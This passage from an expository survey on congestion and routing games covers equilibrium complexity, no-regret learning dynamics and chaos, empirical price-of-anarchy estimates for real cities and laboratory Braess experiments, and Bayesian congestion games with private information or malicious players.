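Babichenko and Rubinstein therefore add two more players who choose a second point y. All four receive a tiny multiple of the height at x, minus the squared distance between x and y. To stay close to each other, the two pairs must concentrate their choices in a small area. If that area slopes, a step of length δ uphill adds about δ² to the squared distance and an amount proportional to δ to the height. For small enough δ, the gain in height outweighs the added distance, so the players can be at equilibrium only where there is no slope to climb. Most of the proof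 goes into replacing these four players, who have infinitely many choices, with many players who each have a few.

Their construction did not cover road networks, where every strategy must be a route on a common map. That case had been open since at least 2006. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) settled it in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, proving that the problem is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS even when the delay on each road is proportional to the number of drivers on it. They first proved the result for games in which pairs of linked players share a payoff, then translated those games into networks.

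The evidence that mixed equilibria are hard to find is weaker than for pure equilibria. Babichenko and Rubinstein point out that problems this low in the complexity hierarchy could plausibly have polynomial-time algorithms, although other researchers have derived hardness from cryptographic assumptions. The difficulty also depends on requiring high precision, because gradient descent can find a rough solution quickly. Correlated equilibria are easy to find, and players can approach coarse correlated equilibria just by learning from experience.

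### Everybody learns at once

The simplest way to learn is to choose whatever has worked best so far. If everybody does this, they can keep switching roads together, just as when all four drivers respond at once. On two identical roads whose cost equals the load, each driver would have a cost of 4 every morning, while a driver who always took the same road would have averaged 2.5. Hartline (2026) shows in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that any rule without randomness can fail in this way against some sequence of costs.

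The multiplicative weights update shifts probabilities gradually instead. Each player gives every resource a weight, starting at 1, and picks a resource with probability equal to its share of the total weight. After each round the player updates every weight:

new weight of r = old weight of r × (1 − ε)^(cost of r in that round)

For a resource the player didn't use, the cost is what they would have incurred by using it. The step size ε lies between 0 and 1, and a larger ε makes the player react more strongly.

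With ε = 1/2, a weight halves for every unit of cost. In the four-driver game, each driver starts with an even chance of taking A or B. Suppose two drivers take each road on the first morning.

| Road taken | Cost of A | Cost of B | New weight of A | New weight of B | Chance of A next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 1/4 | 1/32 | 8/9 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 2/3 |

All four drivers are now more likely to take A, but those who took B are still more likely than the others to choose B. The drivers are already starting to take different roles.

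With a suitable step size, this rule guarantees low regret whatever the other players do. Hartline divides each payoff by the largest possible one, h, before updating. With k choices, n rounds and a step size of √(ln k / n), the expected regret per round is at most 2h·√(ln k / n). For the four drivers, whose costs never exceed 6, this bound is about 0.32 after 1,000 mornings, with a step size of only about 0.026, and about 0.1 after 10,000.

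### From low regret to equilibrium

In general games, low regret leads only to coarse correlated equilibria, and play may never settle. For nonatomic routing games, however, Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett proved that if all drivers have vanishing regret, the traffic is close to a Wardrop equilibrium on most days. A short version of the argument uses the convexity of the potential. Let x be the loads on a given day and z the Wardrop loads.

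1. On average over the days, the drivers do not pay much more than they would have paid by always travelling as in z, at the costs that x produced. The difference is at most their regret, since z is a mixture of fixed routes.
2. The rate at which the potential rises with the load on a road is that road's cost. Because the potential is convex, the potential at x exceeds the potential at z by no more than the difference in step 1 on the same day.
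3. The average excess of the potential over its minimum is therefore at most the drivers' regret. The excess is never negative, so it can be ten times the regret on at most one day in ten.

The argument fails for atomic players, since their potential is not convex once they can use different probabilities. In the symmetric equilibrium of the four-driver game, each driver takes A with probability 5/6. Suppose three drivers instead take A with probability 0.85 and the fourth with probability 0.8. The fourth driver expects 2.55 others on A, so A has an expected cost of 3.55 and B 3.45, and the fourth driver shifts further towards B. The other three at first expect a cost of 3.5 on both A and B, but as the fourth driver moves away, A becomes cheaper for them. This continues until three drivers take A and one takes B.

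Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos proved a similar result for atomic congestion games in general in 2009. When players make continuous small adjustments of this kind, play approaches "weakly stable" equilibria. In such an equilibrium, if one randomising player settles on one of their choices, every other player remains indifferent among the choices they were using. The symmetric equilibrium of the four drivers is not weakly stable, because if one driver settles on A, the expected cost to the others is 3.67 on A and 3.33 on B. Except for coincidences in the costs, all weakly stable equilibria are pure.

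Players can also learn a symmetric equilibrium, in which they all use the same probabilities, if they all follow a rule designed for it. *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* adds a penalty to each player's costs for probabilities that differ from the group's average. A strong enough penalty makes the potential convex without moving the symmetric equilibrium. On the two roads, any strength above 1 is enough. From any starting point, the most a player can expect to gain by deviating then shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/3) after t rounds, even when players see only the costs and loads of the resources they use. The four drivers would do worse at the symmetric equilibrium than if they took different roles.

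### Large steps, cycles and chaos

All these guarantees need small steps. Suppose one unit of divisible traffic uses two identical roads, and a road takes x hours when a share x of the traffic is on it. At equilibrium the traffic splits evenly and everyone travels for 30 minutes, which is also the best outcome. Suppose drivers follow multiplicative weights and multiply a road's weight by one third for every 12 minutes it takes.

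If 90% of drivers take the first road one day, that road takes 54 minutes and the other takes 6. The 48-minute gap cuts the odds of taking the first road by a factor of 3⁴ = 81, from 9 to 1 down to 1 to 9. The next day 10% take the first road, and the day after 90% do again. Drivers soon fall into this pattern from other starting points. From 60%, the share on the first road goes to 33%, 76%, 16%, 89% and 10%, and then alternates between 90% and 10%.

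The average trip takes 49.2 minutes instead of 30. Each road averages 30 minutes over the two days, so every driver could save about 19 minutes by picking one road and staying on it. Because the drivers' regret doesn't shrink, the theorem of Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett doesn't apply to them.

The same drivers would settle at an even split with 30% less traffic, because the gaps in travel time would be smaller and they would overshoot less. With twice as much traffic, more than 99% of them would be on the same road on any given day. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski, Misiurewicz and Piliouras, 2019) studies this effect of growing traffic. On two identical roads with linear costs the price of anarchy is 1, but as traffic grows, the drivers' average cost while learning approaches twice the optimum, which is the cost when everyone takes the same road.

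Traffic can behave chaotically when the roads are unequal. With four units of divisible traffic on the roads from the four-driver game, the equilibrium has three units on A. Drivers converge to it if they halve a road's weight for each unit of cost, but if they halve it for every quarter of a unit, the equilibrium becomes unstable, and the game has a three-day cycle with about 1.06, 4.00 and 3.94 units on A. Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that a continuous rule on an interval with a three-step cycle also has cycles of every length, and infinitely many starting points from which it never settles into any cycle.

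The average load on A over the three days is exactly 3, its equilibrium load. If one road had a lower average cost, the odds of taking it would grow without limit instead of repeating with the cycle. The average total cost over the cycle is about 15.8, compared with 12 at equilibrium, because the extra cost on crowded days exceeds the reduction on quiet days. Someone who looked only at average traffic counts would miss this difference and conclude that the roads were at equilibrium.

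Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras found cycles and chaos even with only two players in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (2017). Suppose two players choose between two identical servers whose cost equals the load, and each picks the first server with probability p. A player expects a cost of 1 + p on the first server and 2 − p on the second, a gap of 2p − 1. The gap in hours between the two identical roads was the same, so players who start with the same p and react as strongly as those drivers also swing between 90% and 10%. But if the players instead multiply each weight by 1 − ε × cost, with ε below 1/2 so that no weight becomes negative, the even split remains stable.

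The swings do more harm when delay rises more steeply with load. If the delay on each of two identical roads is the load raised to the power d, an even split gives everyone a delay of (1/2)^d, and putting everybody on one road gives a delay of 1, which is 2^d times as long. Piliouras and colleagues proved in 2026 that two other standard learning rules, one of them a form of gradient descent, can reach this average ratio in nonatomic games and can also be chaotic. For the fourth-power delays that traffic engineers use, the ratio is 16, while the price of anarchy is at most 2.15.

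They argue that the convergence guarantees depend on scaling down each player's steps by the highest congestion the network could have. With a larger population, each driver must therefore react less to a given delay. Drivers who react to a ten-minute delay in a large city as strongly as they would in a small town may never reach an equilibrium.

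## What do real roads and laboratory groups show?

Estimates of the price of anarchy on real road networks range from almost 1 to about 1.5, compared with a worst case of 2.15 for the cost function that traffic engineers use most. In the laboratory, groups of 18 people come close to equilibrium on average, even when the equilibrium makes all of them worse off, but many individuals keep changing routes. The laboratory results are more reliable because an experimenter who sets the costs can calculate the equilibrium and the optimum exactly, whereas researchers have to estimate both on a real network.

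### Boston, London and New York

Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, modelled the principal roads of three cities as nonatomic games. They did not observe any drivers. They took the layout of the roads and the number of lanes from Google Maps, assumed a speed limit of 35 miles per hour and a capacity of about 2,000 vehicles per hour per lane, and used a steep version of the Bureau of Public Roads formula:

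travel time = time on the empty road × (1 + 0.2 × (traffic ÷ capacity)^10)

Youn and colleagues model all the traffic in each city as making a single trip, such as Harvard Square to Boston Common. In their model, driving along a road at capacity takes 20% longer than driving along it when it is empty, and at one and a half times capacity it takes more than 12 times as long. For each volume of traffic, they found the equilibrium by minimising the potential and the optimum by minimising total travel time.

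| City | Junctions | Road segments | Trip | Highest ratio | Single closures that shorten the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 88 | 246 | Harvard Square to Boston Common | 1.30 | 6 |
| London | 82 | 217 | Borough to Farringdon | 1.24 | 7 |
| New York | 125 | 319 | Washington Market Park to Queens Midtown Tunnel | 1.28 | 12 |

Boston's price of anarchy peaks at 10,000 vehicles per hour, which Youn and colleagues consider a realistic volume. At that volume, drivers spend 30% more time travelling than under the best routing. Even the peaks are far below the worst possible ratio for costs of degree 10, which is about 3.5.

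The last column counts the streets that cause Braess's paradox, where closing a road makes travel at equilibrium faster. Youn and colleagues point out that other starting points and destinations would give different streets, so the counts do not identify streets that a city should close. Gisches and Rapoport (2012), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, describe the field evidence for the paradox as mostly anecdotal. In one example, major road improvements in central Stuttgart failed to bring the expected benefits.

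Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, used recorded traffic in Eastern Massachusetts to infer how many people travel between each pair of places and how delay depends on load. They then computed the equilibrium and the optimum from the resulting model. The price of anarchy averaged about 1.5. The inference assumes that the recorded traffic is a Wardrop equilibrium, so the study cannot test that assumption.

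### Commutes in Singapore

*Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) uses records of real trips and does not compute an equilibrium or an optimum. Students in Singapore carried sensors that logged their location every 13 seconds for up to four days. After cleaning, the data covered the morning trips of 15,875 students to 89 schools by car, bus or metro.

Monnot and colleagues compared the time each trip took with the time Google's directions service gave for it without congestion. No planner could get everybody to school faster than these uncongested times, so the ratio of recorded to uncongested time is an upper limit on the inefficiency. They called this ratio the "stress of catastrophe", and the journal version, *Routing Games in the Wild* (2022), renames it the Free-flow Index.

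The ratio was 1.34 overall, 1.18 for public transport and 1.86 for cars. The figure for cars includes all the delay that drivers cause one another. The method cannot separate the delay that better routing would remove from the delay that would remain under any routing, so the true price of anarchy for Singapore's drivers could be close to 1 or well above 4/3.

The trips also give some evidence on whether commuters had settled into regular choices. Among students with at least two recorded mornings, 65% always used the same type of transport, private or public. Of these students, about 94% also took the same route every day.

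People can repeat a route that isn't their fastest, so Monnot and colleagues compared travel times within groups of students who lived within about 400 metres of each other, left for the same school in the same 20 minutes, and used the same kind of transport. At an equilibrium, travel times within a group should be about equal. Students who were not the fastest in their group took an average of 6 minutes longer than the fastest, and the median difference was 4 minutes 40 seconds. The average trip was 29 minutes. Some of the slower students may have preferred a cheaper or cooler route, or one they could share with friends.

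Chance may also explain part of the gap. In 113 of the 230 groups that appeared on more than one day, the same student was fastest every time, which Monnot and colleagues take as a sign of consistency. But the groups contained only about 2.5 trips on average, and with two students observed on two days, the same student would be fastest on both days half the time by chance.

### Why light and heavy traffic are efficient

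A worst-case bound describes the worst network at the worst level of traffic. In Pigou's example, the ratio reaches 4/3 only when there is exactly enough traffic to make the narrow road as slow as the wide one. The table gives the total travel time for other amounts of traffic, where the narrow road takes x hours at load x and the wide road always takes one hour.

| Traffic | Equilibrium | Optimum | Ratio |
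|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.75 | 1.03 |

When traffic is light, a planner would send everybody down the narrow road, just as drivers choose to go themselves. When traffic is heavy, most drivers take the wide road with or without a planner, and a planner can save all drivers combined only a quarter of an hour, however many there are.

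Youn and colleagues explain why networks with affine costs behave this way in general. If a road carrying traffic x has cost ax + b, it contributes ax² + bx to the social cost and ax²/2 + bx to the potential, which the equilibrium minimises. In light traffic the bx terms dominate both sums, so minimising either one gives nearly the same routing. In heavy traffic the x² terms dominate, and halving all of them does not change which routing is best. The equilibrium and optimal routings differ most when the terms are of similar size.

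Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017), in *When is selfish routing bad?*, proved that the price of anarchy approaches 1 in both light and heavy traffic in every network with polynomial costs, provided that each trip keeps the same share of total traffic. This is consistent with the 4/3 bound for affine costs. For any given amount of traffic, some network reaches that bound, but the price of anarchy in that network still falls towards 1 as traffic grows or shrinks far enough. If every trip has a single fastest route on empty roads, the price of anarchy is exactly 1 up to some level of traffic.

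The theorem assumes that costs grow regularly, which roughly means that doubling the load multiplies the cost by a factor that approaches a constant at very high or very low loads. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give a counterexample with three parallel roads, where two of the cost functions always increase but fluctuate around a power of the load. The ratio then oscillates between two values above 1 instead of approaching 1. They don't expect this problem with ordinary road and queueing formulas, because these are polynomial or similarly smooth.

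According to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019), the ratios for Boston, London and New York all start at 1, oscillate at intermediate volumes and return to 1. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a standard test network based on Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 528 pairs of start and end points and five possible routes for each. The ratio is 1 up to about 37,000 trips per hour and only 1.005 at the network's median demand of 360,000. The city had about 72,000 residents in 1970, so that demand cannot be a count of real hourly traffic, and the 1.005 is weak evidence about Sioux Falls itself.

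They also suggest that light traffic explains the low inefficiency in Singapore. They based this on *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), an earlier version of the Singapore study that put the ratio between 1.11 and 1.22. The later figure of 1.86 for cars fits this explanation less well, because it means car trips took nearly twice as long as on empty roads.

Monnot and colleagues stress that a city in gridlock can have a price of anarchy of 1, because by then even a planner could do little about the congestion. A ratio near 1 in heavy traffic therefore doesn't show that the roads work well.

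### Drivers who ignore long detours

Worst-case networks also rely on routes that few people would consider. On empty roads, Pigou's narrow road takes no time and the wide road takes an hour, so the wide road is infinitely longer. In *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing*, Benita, Bilò and colleagues (2020) used the Singapore data to compare commuters' routes with the shortest routes, measured without congestion. Close to 80% of commuters took a route less than twice as long as the shortest one.

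They then worked out the price of anarchy for nonatomic games in which nobody considers a route more than twice as long as the shortest. With fourth-power costs, the worst case falls from 2.15 to 1.70, and to 1.37 if the available routes share no junctions along the way. For linear costs and separate routes, it falls from 4/3 to 8/7. A modified Pigou example reaches 8/7. The narrow road takes 1 + x hours when a share x of the traffic uses it, and the wide road always takes 2 hours. At equilibrium all the traffic takes the narrow road, for an average of 2 hours, while an even split would average 1.75.

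Network layout therefore matters once drivers rule out long detours, whereas in the standard theory two parallel roads can be as bad as any network. The new bounds don't strictly apply to Singapore, because about a fifth of commuters took longer routes.

### Two roads, 200 times

Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, ran 12 sessions with 18 participants each, mostly law and economics students in Bonn. In each of 200 rounds, everyone chose between a main road, which took 6 + 2n minutes with n users, and a side road, which took 12 + 3n. Participants earned more for shorter trips. They were not given the formulas and knew only that the main road was faster if equal numbers used both.

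In every pure equilibrium, 12 players take the main road and 6 the side road, and each trip takes 30 minutes. The average number on the side road was 5.98 in the six sessions where players learned only their own travel time, and 6.06 in the six where they also learned the time on the other road.

However, between four and five of the 18 players changed roads each round on average, and the number on the side road was still fluctuating at the end, with a standard deviation between 1.5 and 1.9 in every session. These fluctuations increased the group's travel time by about 2.7%. Mixed strategies do not explain the switching well either, because players would have changed roads 72% more often if they had all used the symmetric mixed equilibrium.

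Players who switched roads more often earned less. Selten and colleagues classified 44% of players as direct responders, who tend to leave a road after a bad trip, and 14% as contrary responders, who tend to stay because they expect others to leave. The other 42% did not clearly fit either description.

Feedback on both roads reduced the average number of road changes per round from 4.8 to 4.3 and made the loads slightly steadier. One likely reason is that players who saw only their own travel time had to try the other road to find out how long it took.

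Selten and colleagues also simulated players who choose a rule more often the more it has earned them. Only one of the 12,100 sets of starting values they tried made the simulation match six statistics from the experiment, including the amount of switching.

### Braess's network in the laboratory

In the game with two roads, the equilibrium is almost as good as the best outcome. Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, tested whether people also reach an equilibrium that is bad for all of them. In their first experiment, 18 players chose routes in a version of Braess's network, where each of two narrow roads costs 10 times its number of users and each of two wide roads always costs 210. Without a link between the two routes, each of which has one narrow and one wide road, nine players take each route at equilibrium and each player's cost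 is 10 × 9 + 210 = 300. With a free link, everybody uses both narrow roads at equilibrium and each player's cost is 180 + 180 = 360.

Players received 420 points per round minus their travel cost, so the link cut their equilibrium earnings from 120 points to 60. Three groups played 40 rounds without the link and then 40 with it, and the other three played in the opposite order. The order made no difference. *Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game* (Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues, 2007) reports that by the 40th round with the link, every player in all six groups was using it.

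Aoki and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight groups of 18 Japanese students. In the two control groups, players earned an average of 95.5 points per round without the link and 46.5 with it, where equilibrium play would have given 100 and 40. Before trying the link, 83 of the 144 participants said they would prefer to play with it, but after 40 rounds only 10 did. A few players avoided the link until the end, and one of them did so consistently enough to raise the whole group's earnings.

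Gisches and Rapoport used a larger network, in which adding two free links increased the number of routes from four to six. They ran ten groups of 18 students at the University of Arizona. At equilibrium, the links raise each player's cost from 190 to 240, and every player takes one of the two new routes. In the last ten of 60 rounds, an average of about 15 or 16 of the 18 players did so.

After each round, half of the groups saw everyone's choices and earnings, while players in the other half saw only their own earnings and how many had taken the same route. With the links in place, the fully informed groups moved towards the equilibrium faster and so earned less, 56.6 points per round compared with 62.9. They also earned slightly less without the links, where the equilibrium was better. In the Bonn experiment, by contrast, more feedback raised earnings.

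Individual behaviour varied widely here too. In one session that Gisches and Rapoport describe as typical, four players switched routes on almost every round, while another stayed on one route for all 60 rounds with the links and on one route for all 60 rounds without them.

A new link can do more damage when players also share some costs, as taxi passengers do. In *The Braess Paradox and Coordination Failure in Directed Networks with Mixed Externalities*, nine of ten groups coordinated on the best equilibrium before the experimenters added a link. Afterwards, a large share of players switched to the new route, and travel costs rose by 37% on average.

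### How much the estimates depend on assumptions

To compute the optimum for a city, researchers need the number of people making every trip and the cost function of every road. Monnot and colleagues avoided this step because errors in either carry through to the final ratio. The choice of cost function alone can raise the worst-case ratio from 2.15, for the fourth power that traffic engineers usually use, to 3.5, for the tenth power that Youn and colleagues used. The two estimates for the Boston area, a peak of 1.30 and an average of 1.5, are based on different roads, trips and ways of obtaining the cost functions, so comparing them does not show which is more accurate.

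Laboratory experiments avoid these problems but are much smaller. Aoki and colleagues describe an earlier test of Braess's network with groups of 10, 20 and 40 people, who chose among at most three routes. Such experiments show that people can find an equilibrium by trial and error when the same group plays the same game dozens of times. A commuter in a large city has far more routes to choose from and faces different drivers and conditions each day.

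All the city models also hold the number of drivers fixed. If better routing made trips faster, more people might drive, and the saving could be smaller than these ratios imply.

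## What changes when players have private information?

The models so far assume that every driver knows how many others are travelling, how much each adds to the load and where each is going. Commuters usually know only their own load and destination. If players agree on how likely the possibilities are, a pure equilibrium still exists for any cost functions, as long as every player adds the same amount to the load. When players don't know how much traffic the others bring, a pure equilibrium is guaranteed only for special cost functions. There is no such guarantee if a player might be trying to harm the others.

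### Types and a common prior

In the late 1960s the economist John Harsanyi worked out how to turn a game with missing information into an ordinary one. Whatever a player knows privately is that player's type. The game then runs as follows:

1. Chance draws a type for every player, and perhaps a state of the roads, from a probability distribution that all the players know. Game theorists call it the common prior.
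2. Each player learns their own type and uses it to update their beliefs about everything else.
3. All the players choose at the same time.

A pure strategy is now a function from types to choices, such as "take the slow link if I have little to send and the fast one otherwise". In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, each type's choice minimises its expected cost, given its beliefs and the other players' strategies. This cost does not depend on what the player would have done as another type. We can therefore treat every type as a separate player in a game of complete information, as *Effects of Information Heterogeneity in Bayesian Routing Games* (2016) does.

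Suppose each of the four drivers from the two-road example travels on half the mornings, independently of the others. A driver's type is whether they are travelling. If all four plan to take road A, a driver who sets out expects 1.5 others there, for an expected cost of 2.5, compared with 3 on an empty road B. The only pure Bayes-Nash equilibrium is for all four to plan to take A. This would no longer be an equilibrium if the drivers travelled on more than two thirds of mornings.

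On one morning in 16, all four drivers travel, and any one of them would have done better by taking B alone. *Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games* (2013) counts this as a weakness of the Bayesian approach, because the equilibrium need not hold once the types are known. It also objects that the equilibrium depends on players knowing the prior. A driver who wrongly believed that each of the others travels on 80% of mornings would expect a cost of 3.4 on A and plan to take B.

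Researchers have used types to describe several kinds of ignorance about congestion:

- Players may not know how much traffic the others bring. Gairing, Monien and Tiemann (2006), in *Selfish Routing with Incomplete Information*, studied this case for parallel links.
- They may not know where the others are going. In *Price of Stability in Games of Incomplete Information* (2015), a type can be the pair of places that a player needs to connect.
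- They may not know the state of the roads. The 2016 paper on information heterogeneity has a possible incident on the network and drivers who subscribe to different traffic information services.
- They may not know who is present. Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2019), in *Price of Anarchy in Bernoulli Congestion Games with Affine Costs*, let each player take part with a known probability, as in the example above.

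### Averaging Rosenthal's potential

Suppose that every player adds 1 to the load. Once chance has drawn the types and the state of the roads, what remains is an ordinary congestion game, which has Rosenthal's potential. Take the average of these potentials over everything that chance might draw:

average potential = the sum, over every possible draw, of (probability of the draw) × (Rosenthal's potential when all players follow their strategies in that draw)

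If one player switches strategies, that player's cost and the potential change by the same amount in every draw. Their averages therefore change by the same amount, so the average potential is an exact potential of the Bayesian game. With finitely many types and choices, some combination of strategies has the lowest average potential, and it is a pure Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

In the example, the average potential is 3.5 when all four drivers plan to use A and 3.75 when one of them plans to use B instead. That driver's expected cost, counting mornings at home as zero, also rises by 0.25, from 1.25 to 1.5.

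The argument places no condition on the cost functions, so it covers the 2015 paper's network design games, where the users of a link split its price and pay less as more of them join. It also doesn't require independent types. The averaging works in the same way if, for example, bad weather keeps all the drivers at home together. *Congestion Models and Weighted Bayesian Potential Games* (Facchini, van Megen and colleagues, 1997) extended Rosenthal's model to incomplete information and showed that the resulting games have potentials and pure equilibria. Cominetti and colleagues give a short version of the proof for players who may or may not take part.

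The players do need to share a prior. Suppose both drivers have weight 1 in the game with the lorry and the motorcycle, which has four links. Either the two L links or the two Q links are prone to jams. A link prone to jams costs each user the number of drivers on it, and any other link always costs 1. Driver 1 thinks that the L links are the problem with probability 0.6, driver 2 thinks the same of the Q links, and each knows the other's belief. Neither has any private evidence, so they disagree only because their priors differ.

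As before, the drivers always share exactly one link, and either can change which kind it is by switching routes. Driver 1 expects a cost of 2.6 when they share an L link and 2.4 when they share a Q link. Driver 2 expects the reverse. One of them always wants to switch, so there is no pure equilibrium.

Disagreement of this kind gives each player their own expected cost function for every resource. Tiemann (2007), in a thesis also called *Selfish Routing with Incomplete Information*, models cost uncertainty this way and shows that a pure equilibrium can fail to exist even when these functions are affine. *Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (2018) contrasts this with a common prior, under which drivers' expected costs differ only because they have received different information. Two drivers can then hold the same opposing beliefs after seeing different signals, but the game also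 includes what each would have done after other signals, and the average potential takes all of these into account. Despite disagreement, a pure equilibrium also exists in a resource selection game with players of equal weight if nobody expects a cost to fall as the load rises, by Milchtaich's theorem on player-specific costs.

There may also be infinitely many types, for example if a type is an exact departure time. Players then have infinitely many strategies, and it takes a separate proof to show that some combination of them has the lowest potential. *Pure-strategy equilibrium in Bayesian potential games with absolutely continuous information* (2023) proves this for games with finitely many actions. Roughly, the condition in its title means that anything impossible under independently drawn types must also be impossible under the prior. The condition fails, for example, when two players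 always receive the same random real number.

### When players hide how much traffic they bring

If types are amounts of traffic, the players have different weights, and the potential from the previous argument no longer works in general. Gairing, Monien and Tiemann found one that works for affine costs c_r(x) = a_r·x + b_r, where x is the load on resource r. If a type with traffic w expects traffic L from the other players on resource r, its expected cost there is c_r(L + w). This formula relies on affine costs, because for other cost functions the expected cost of a random load can differ from the cost of the expected load.

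Their potential adds up the following amount for every type of every player and every resource r that the type uses:

(probability of the type) × w × [c_r(L + w) + c_r(w)]

Suppose that a type with probability p and traffic w starts to use resource r.

1. The sum gains a term for this type, p·w·[c_r(L + w) + c_r(w)].
2. The terms for other players' types on r also grow, because each of them now expects more traffic there. If such a type has traffic v and occurs together with the new arrival with probability q, its term grows by a_r·q·v·w. Adding up over all of them gives p·w·a_r·L, since L is the sum of the amounts v, each multiplied by q/p.
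3. Since c_r(w) + a_r·L equals c_r(L + w), the total increase is 2·p·w·c_r(L + w).

Leaving a resource lowers the potential by the corresponding amount. When a type switches resources, the potential therefore changes by 2pw times the change in that type's expected cost. Every improving move lowers the potential, so a pure Bayes-Nash equilibrium exists, whether or not the types are independent.

Step 2 needs affine costs. If the cost curve bends, the amount by which an extra w units of traffic raise another type's cost depends on how much traffic was already there, and the terms no longer add up to something that involves only the mover's own cost. No other formula would extend the result to all cost functions, because the game with the lorry and the motorcycle is a Bayesian game with one type per player and has no pure equilibrium.

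Gairing, Monien and Tiemann also give an example in which a player's best link depends on their type. Two links have capacities 1 and 5, and the delay on each link is its traffic divided by its capacity. User 1 has traffic 1 or 5 with equal chance, and user 2 always has traffic 10.

| Type | Delay on the slow link | Delay on the fast link | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 2, traffic 10 | At least 10 | At most 2.6 | Fast |
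| User 1, traffic 1 | 1 | 2.2 | Slow |
| User 1, traffic 5 | 5 | 3 | Fast |

User 2 prefers the fast link whatever user 1 does, because user 1 sends only 3 units on average and user 2's expected delay there is at most (3 + 10)/5. The other two rows assume that user 2 is on the fast link. In the only pure equilibrium, user 2 uses the fast link and user 1 uses a different link for each of its two types.

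On identical links with independent types, there is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium in which each player uses the same link whatever their type. A polynomial-time algorithm finds one by replacing each player's traffic with its expected value, then assigning players in order from the largest to the smallest, each to the link with the least traffic so far. This is an equilibrium because a player's own traffic adds the same delay on every link, so only the others' expected traffic matters, and a player's type gives no information about the others' traffic when types are independent.

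The shortcut fails when types are correlated, even on identical links. Suppose that three users have traffic 1, 2 and 1 on half of all days and 2, 1 and 1 on the other half, and each user knows which kind of day it is. If users 1 and 2 stay on separate links, user 3 does best to join user 1 on the first kind of day and user 2 on the second. Gairing, Monien and Tiemann left open how hard it is to compute a pure equilibrium when types are correlated on identical links, or when types are independent but the links have different capacities.

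Private information also gives players more ways to randomise in equilibrium. Suppose that links are identical, types are independent, and every player gives positive probability to each of their pure strategies. The players are then at equilibrium if and only if each of them sends the same expected traffic to every link. When traffic is known, every player must therefore pick each link with equal probability. But if there are two links and a player's traffic is equally likely to be 1 or 3, that player could pick each link with probability 0.5 whatever their traffic, or send the large traffic to link 1 with probability 0.6 and the small traffic there with probability 0.2. Both rules put one unit on each link on average, so the other players do equally well against either. All these equilibria give a player the same expected cost, which is the highest that player can have in any equilibrium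 on identical links.

### Players who may be malicious

In all of these games, every type wants to lower its own cost. *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (Gairing, 2008) lets each player be selfish or, with some probability, malicious. A malicious player tries to maximize the selfish players' average cost, like someone who floods a website with requests to slow it down for others. The other players know the probability but not whether a given player is malicious.

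A game with two players and three identical servers can lack a pure equilibrium when one player may be malicious. Each server's cost equals its load, player 2 is selfish, and player 1 is malicious with probability p > 0. The malicious type of player 1 does the most harm by choosing the same server as player 2, which raises player 2's expected cost to at least 1 + p. The selfish type of player 1 occupies at most one other server, so the third is empty and player 2 gains by moving there. The malicious type then follows, so the two players can keep making improving moves forever and no potential can exist. The malicious type has the same role as the player who wanted company in Milchtaich and Zalkind's game.

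With only two servers, player 2 may be unable to do better by moving. If the selfish type of player 1 is on the other server, player 2 has an expected cost of 1 + p by staying and 1 + (1 − p) by moving, and so stays if p is at most 1/2. Gairing gives an exact condition for games with any number of players, identical servers open to all of them, and the same positive probability of malice for everyone. A pure equilibrium exists if and only if this probability is at most 1/2 and either there are two servers or the number of servers divides the number of players. For example, when the probability is at most 1/2, a game with three servers has a pure equilibrium for six players but not for seven.

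Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete when players have access to different servers. Gairing proved that this is true even if costs are linear, each player uses one server and only one player might be malicious. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to set variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds, where a condition such as "x is true or y is false" holds if at least one of its parts does.

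- Player 2 from the example gets a fourth server as a refuge, where player 1 cannot follow. The cost there equals the load, so player 2 stays only if nobody else comes. With company, player 2 would have a cost of at least 2 and would do better on an empty server among the original three, where the chase begins again.
- Each variable becomes a player who can use a "true" server, a "false" server or the refuge. The true and false servers cost 1.5 times their load. A variable's player who is alone on one of them has a cost of 1.5 and stays. One who has to share has a cost of at least 3 and would rather join player 2 in the refuge for 2.
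- Each condition becomes a player who can use only the servers that would be free of variable players if one of its parts held. For "x is true or y is false", these are the "false" server of x and the "true" server of y.

If some setting of the variables satisfies every condition, each condition's player can find a server without a variable's player on it, and the game has a pure equilibrium. If no setting does, some condition's player must share a server with a variable's player. The variable's player then moves to the refuge and drives player 2 out, so there is no pure equilibrium. An algorithm that could quickly tell whether the game has a pure equilibrium would therefore also solve the puzzle, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

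### When the number of players is random

Cominetti and colleagues' model has a fixed list of potential players, each with a known chance of taking part. Without such a list, it takes some care even to state players' beliefs. Milchtaich (2004), in *Random-Player Games*, gives the example of a game that is equally likely to have one player or a million identical players. A player in this game should put the odds of having company at a million to one, rather than even, because if many people might have ended up in the game, far more of them do so when there are a million players. The usual model of Bayesian games gives the wrong answer because it assigns beliefs to every player in every state of the world, including states in which that player does not exist.

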